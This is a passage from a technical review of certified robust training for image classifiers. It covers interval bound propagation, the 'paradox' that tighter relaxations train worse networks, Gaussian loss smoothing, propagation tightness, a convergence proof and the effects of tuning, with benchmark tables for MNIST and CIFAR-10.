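Baader, Müller and colleagues proved limits for tighter relaxations, but these cannot explain the gap either, because they rule out only bounds that are exact on every box.

### The training objective

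For an image $x$ with label $t$, let $B(x)$ be the box of allowed perturbations. Robust training would ideally choose the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average worst-case loss

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,t)}\;\max_{x'\in B(x)}\;\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne t}e^{f_i(x')-f_t(x')}\Big).$$

The inner maximum is too expensive to compute exactly. Adversarial training replaces it with the loss at an attacked image, which can only be too low. Interval bound propagation (IBP) training replaces it with an upper bound. It describes each box by its centre $c$ and a vector $\rho$ of radii, one per neuron. An affine layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ changes them as follows:

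$$c\mapsto Wc+b,\qquad \rho\mapsto|W|\rho,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU acts on the two ends of each interval separately. At the last layer, interval analysis gives an upper bound $\bar u_i$ on each score difference $f_i-f_t$. The loss rises with each of these differences, so

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{IBP}}=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne t}e^{\bar u_i}\Big)$$

is at least as large as the worst-case loss. Training minimises it by ordinary backpropagation through the formulas for $c$ and $\rho$.

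*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a small two-class example. The wrong class's score stays at least 0.3 below the correct class's on the whole box, so the prediction is robust, but the interval upper bound on the wrong score minus the correct score is $+0.6$. The true worst-case loss is $\ln(1+e^{-0.3})\approx0.55$, while the IBP loss is $\ln(1+e^{0.6})\approx1.04$. Training therefore keeps changing a network that already classifies this box correctly.

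Training can reduce the IBP loss without teaching the network to classify images. A network that gives all ten classes the same score on every image has exact bounds and a loss of $\ln10\approx2.30$. The bounds of a randomly initialised network can be loose enough to make its loss much higher. To keep training stable, engineers start with radius 0 and gradually increase the radius to the target.

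The best current methods deliberately loosen the training objective. SABR finds an adversarial example and applies interval analysis only to a small box around it. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss. These losses may be lower than the true worst-case loss, but the certificates remain valid because a verifier produces them after training. At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP certifies 64.41% of the test images and plain IBP certifies 55.99%. Both use the same architecture, training images and verifier, so the training method accounts for more than eight points of plain IBP's shortfall. At 8/255, the difference is only 0.13 points.

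### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

If loose bounds distort the training objective, training with tighter relaxations should produce better networks. Jovanović and colleagues tested this with five relaxations on four datasets, certifying each network with the same relaxation used to train it. They measured each relaxation's tightness on one MNIST network with standard training, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy plotted against perturbation radius. The table gives their results for convolutional networks at radius 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

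| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified, MNIST | Certified, CIFAR-10 | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | no | no |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory | no | no |

Training with the loosest relaxation produces the best network on both datasets, a pattern that Jovanović and colleagues call the paradox of certified training. The only exception in their experiments is a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, where CROWN-IBP reaches 41.1% and IBP 40.4%.

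They also prove that when one relaxation is always tighter than another, expressive power can't explain why the tighter one gives worse results. For any network, the tighter relaxation certifies at least the same images, so the highest certified accuracy it allows is at least as high. This applies to hBox, which is strictly tighter than IBP but does nine points worse on CIFAR-10. The theorem doesn't settle whether hBox networks generalise worse or are harder to optimise. Jovanović and colleagues argue that they are harder to optimise, because the discontinuity and sensitivity of the loss hinder gradient descent.

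A network with one weight is enough to show that CROWN's lower bound can be discontinuous. Let $y=R(x+w)+1$ with $x$ in $[-1,1]$. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by either $0$ or $x+w$, whichever encloses the smaller area. For $w$ between $-1$ and $0$ it picks $0$, and the lower bound on $y$ is $1$. For $w$ just above $0$ it picks $x+w$, and the lower bound is $w$. As $w$ increases through zero, the bound drops from $1$ to $0$, although the true minimum stays at $1$. The bound's slope with respect to $w$ is $0$ before the drop and $1$ after it, and neither slope gives gradient descent any information about the drop.

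hBox jumps when a neuron stops switching. It uses interval bounds for a ReLU whose input can be positive or negative, but tracks a ReLU that is always on exactly. Consider the difference between two identical neurons $R(x+w)$, which is always zero. As $w$ rises towards 1, hBox's lower bound on this difference falls towards $-2$, then jumps to the exact value 0. Interval analysis also falls to $-2$ but stays there. Its bound is worse, but it is continuous.

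Sensitivity describes how complicated the bounds become as functions of the weights. If the first layer's weights shift by $\delta$ times a fixed direction, interval bounds are piecewise linear in $\delta$. DeepZ and CROWN bounds are ratios of polynomials of degree at most $2\cdot3^BM^{B+1}$, where $M$ is the layer width and $B$ is two less than the number of affine layers. For five affine layers of width 100, this limit is 5.4 billion. The actual degree may be lower, but functions of this kind can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck.

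The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened the bounds of interval analysis. In one version they widened each interval by a fixed amount $\omega$ before every ReLU, which keeps the loss continuous. In other versions they widened it by varying amounts of at most $\omega$, which gives tighter bounds but adds jumps to the loss. With $\omega=1$ on MNIST, the continuous version reached 80.0% certified accuracy, a version with few jumps reached 81.8%, and one with a thousand times as many reached 57.0%. So the benefit of tighter bounds outweighed the harm from a few jumps, but not from many.

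Jovanović and colleagues built many variants of tight relaxations to remove jumps or reduce sensitivity, but most of these changes worsened another property, and training with them never produced better networks than training with IBP.

With better tuning, the paradox holds in fewer settings. In *CTBENCH*, a faster version of CROWN-IBP certifies more images than plain IBP at small radii: 57.11% against 55.99% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 22.14% against 19.82% on TinyImageNet. At 8/255 it still certifies fewer, 32.59% against 35.28%.

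### Smoothing the loss

If the shape of the loss causes the paradox, smoothing the loss should help tight relaxations. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at the weights $\theta$ by its average over random changes to them:

$$\mathcal L_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\,\mathcal L(\theta+\eta).$$

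They prove that the smoothed loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable unless the original loss grows extremely fast. In the one-weight example, smoothing CROWN's lower bound with $\sigma=0.25$ gives it a slope of $\frac12-\frac{1}{0.25\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx-1.1$ at $w=0$, so gradient steps that raise the bound now move $w$ to the side where the bound is 1. The noise has to be the right size. On a small convolutional network, $\sigma=10^{-6}$ left a bad local minimum in place, $\sigma=5\cdot10^{-5}$ removed it, and $\sigma=5\cdot10^{-4}$ made the loss almost flat.

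The exact average takes too much computation, so Balauca and colleagues estimate it in two ways. One, PGPE, needs no gradients. It draws random changes $\eta$, compares the losses at $\theta+\eta$ and $\theta-\eta$, and moves the weights in the directions that lowered the loss. They used PGPE to train a three-layer network with IBP and with DeepPoly, which is equivalent to CROWN, and certified all the networks with MN-BAB.

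| Dataset and radius | IBP | DeepPoly | IBP, smoothed | DeepPoly, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

Among the smoothed networks, DeepPoly always does better than IBP, but this is partly because PGPE lowers IBP's own results by three to four points. In the fairer comparison, between smoothed DeepPoly and ordinary IBP, DeepPoly's disadvantage disappears at the two small radii. On MNIST at 0.3, smoothing reduces the disadvantage from 10.5 to 3.0 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the disadvantage grows from 2.8 to 3.5 points.

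The way PGPE was run complicates these comparisons. It used 256 loss evaluations per step, so each step explored at most 128 directions, far fewer than the number of weights. This slows training and may hide some of the benefit. On the other hand, every PGPE run started from an adversarially trained network, while the ordinary runs started from random weights, so some of DeepPoly's improvement may come from the better starting point.

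The other estimator, RGS, averages the gradients at two randomly changed copies of the weights and is up to 40 times faster. Balauca and colleagues ran it with the same settings as ordinary training. On a five-layer network, it raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 95.95% to 97.15% on MNIST at 0.1 and from 53.16% to 54.91% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. These gains are smaller but easier to attribute to smoothing. Even without smoothing, DeepPoly beat plain IBP on this network, by 7.8 points on CIFAR-10, so the paradox was already absent.

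In the same experiment, a wider five-layer network with 1.25 million parameters reached 59.34% at 2/255 with smoothed DeepPoly. Plain IBP reaches only 55.99% at that radius with a seven-layer network of 17.2 million parameters, so it does not fall short only because its network is too small. DeepPoly still takes too much computation for the larger network, where the best results, including those of AD-CERT from 2026, come from losses that mix intervals with attacks.

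### Propagation tightness and its price

Mao, Müller and colleagues studied how IBP training makes such loose bounds usable. Two linear layers turn a box with radius $\varepsilon$ in every coordinate into a set whose exact radii are $|W_2W_1|\mathbf 1\varepsilon$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. Interval analysis returns $|W_2||W_1|\mathbf 1\varepsilon$, because it takes absolute values before terms can cancel. They define propagation tightness as the ratio of the two,

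$$\tau=\frac{|W_2W_1|\,\mathbf 1}{|W_2||W_1|\,\mathbf 1},$$

computed separately for each output. A value of 1 means exact bounds, and a value near 0 means very loose ones. In a ReLU network, they compute the ratio for boxes so small that no neuron switches on or off.

For example, the orthogonal matrix $M=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$ applied twice gives the identity, so the exact radius stays at $\varepsilon$, but interval analysis gives $2\varepsilon$, so $\tau=\frac12$. The product of the layers' 2-norms equals the true Lipschitz constant, 1. Orthogonal layers can therefore be poor for interval bounds even though they are ideal for Euclidean certificates.

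For $\tau$ to be 1, all paths from a given input to a given output must have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. With $d$ inputs, $d$ outputs and no zero weights, one can then choose the signs of only $2d-1$ of the $d^2$ entries of $W_2W_1$. For $d=100$, this is 199 out of 10,000. Mao, Müller and colleagues infer that tight interval bounds restrict a network severely. Their condition covers exact bounds in linear networks, so it does not contradict the approximation theorem, but it suggests that training that pushes $\tau$ towards 1 reduces the freedom to choose these signs.

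Randomly initialised networks are far from meeting this condition. With a hidden layer of 500 neurons, $\tau$ is initially about 0.056, and it falls exponentially with depth. Mao, Müller and colleagues prove that IBP training raises $\tau$ in linear networks under certain assumptions, and they measured the effect on a four-layer network for CIFAR-10. In the table, COLT uses no interval bounds, and IBP-R uses them only as a weak penalty. Some of the figures for these two methods come from earlier papers.

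| Method | $\tau$ at 2/255 | Clean | Certified | $\tau$ at 8/255 | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

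At both radii, clean accuracy falls as $\tau$ rises. At 2/255 this loss is unnecessary, because IBP-R has a $\tau$ of only 0.033 and better clean and certified accuracy than IBP. At 8/255 the networks with the tightest bounds have the highest certified accuracy. *CTBENCH* found that certified accuracy in its seven-layer networks consistently fell as tightness rose at small radii, but had no clear relation to tightness at large radii. High tightness is therefore avoidable at small radii, but at large radii nobody has yet found a training method that does much better without it.

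Experiments with depth point to optimisation error. Mao, Müller and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and measured the share of training images that interval analysis certified. This share peaked at seven layers and then fell. A shortage of data cannot explain the fall, because the share was measured on the training images. Limited expressive power should not explain it either, provided the added layers are wide enough to copy their inputs. Values are non-negative after a ReLU, so an added identity layer with its own ReLU changes neither the values nor their interval bounds. With that width, deeper networks can do everything that shallower ones can, but training fails to find the solution.

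Wider networks did steadily better on the training images, though the gains shrank as width grew. A bottleneck loosens interval bounds even when it loses no information. If images had only 40 degrees of freedom, one linear layer could compress them to 40 numbers and another could restore them exactly. But for randomly oriented data in a high-dimensional space, interval analysis of the two layers would enlarge the box's radius about 25-fold, compared with about fivefold for exact bounds.

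Widening the network improves certified accuracy on test images only slightly. Doubling the width of the usual seven-layer network at 2/255 raised certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% with IBP and from 60.87% to 62.03% with IBP-R. Mao, Müller and colleagues write that more width improved certified accuracy in every setting, but their figures for IBP at 8/255 fall slightly, from 34.17% to 33.98%. At least on this scale, extra width does not close the gap by itself.

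Interval training also switches off many neurons, but this apparent loss of capacity does not always come with lower accuracy. Mao, Balauca and Vechev found that on MNIST at radius 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP deactivate more neurons than plain IBP and still have better clean and certified accuracy. (TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and attacks for the rest.) At radius 0.3, both methods keep more neurons active than IBP does. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods did so at the larger radius.

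### A proof that IBP training can converge

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that IBP training can reach zero certified error on the training set. They consider two-class problems and a ReLU network with one wide hidden layer and random initial weights. Only the hidden layer is trained, using gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They also assume that no two training inputs can become parallel under any allowed perturbation.

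If the radius is small enough and the network wide enough, the IBP loss falls exponentially with high probability until interval analysis certifies every training example. The proof tracks a matrix that determines how a change in the loss on one example affects the bounds on all the others. In a very wide network, each weight changes only slightly during training, so few neurons switch on or off and the matrix stays close to its initial value. The loss keeps falling as long as the matrix's smallest eigenvalue remains positive.

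The conditions are far from those met in practice. The permitted radius shrinks rapidly as the number of examples and the input dimension grow, and for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 it is many orders of magnitude below 8/255. Even without perturbations, the required width grows with the eighth power of the number of examples if the smallest eigenvalue stays the same. Above the permitted radius, the proof does not work at any width, because the initial interval bounds get looser as the network gets wider.

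Wang, Shi and colleagues tested for the same limit by training networks to distinguish the digits 2 and 5 in MNIST. At radius 0.04, a network with 80,000 hidden neurons still had a training error far from zero, and at larger radii training ended close to random guessing. A robust classifier exists for this task, since MNIST training images of different classes lie far apart. But the experiment doesn't show whether the error came from optimisation or from the limits of a single hidden layer. It also kept the radius fixed from the start. With seven layers and a gradually increasing radius, plain IBP certifies 98.26% of the test images for all ten digits at radius 0.1.

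### Tuning and the amount of data

Some of the reported shortfall came from poor experiments. Mao, Balauca and Vechev found mistakes in how earlier implementations handled batch normalisation, a step that rescales each layer's values with statistics from the current batch of images. After they fixed these and tuned the settings, plain IBP's certified accuracy rose from 52.85% to 55.99% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. On MNIST at 0.3, the best newer method had appeared to remove about 8% of IBP's certified errors, but it removed only about 2% after tuning. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, tuning raised IBP's certified accuracy only from 34.97% to 35.28%.

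They also found that networks trained with published settings often overfitted strongly, which is a sign of estimation error. To correct this, they strengthened a penalty on the size of the weights until training and validation performance roughly matched. A network tuned this way that certifies 35% of the test images should certify only a slightly larger share of its training images. Most of the shortfall of interval-trained networks at 8/255 is therefore already present on the training set, whereas Prach and Lampert's Lipschitz networks fell short mainly on test images. More data might still help indirectly, by allowing a weaker penalty.

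Different methods also tend to fail on the same images. On MNIST at radius 0.3, all six certified networks lacked a certificate for the same 452 of the 10,000 test images. If their failures were independent, the expected number would be close to zero. Mao, Balauca and Vechev suggest that some images are intrinsically hard, and they found the same pattern with other architectures and datasets. All six methods use interval bounds, so a shared weakness of these bounds could also explain the overlap. But the best adversarially trained network in the benchmark, which uses no interval bounds, also failed under attack on about 500 of the 10,000 images. If these are largely the same images, the difficulty comes more from the data than from the interval bounds.
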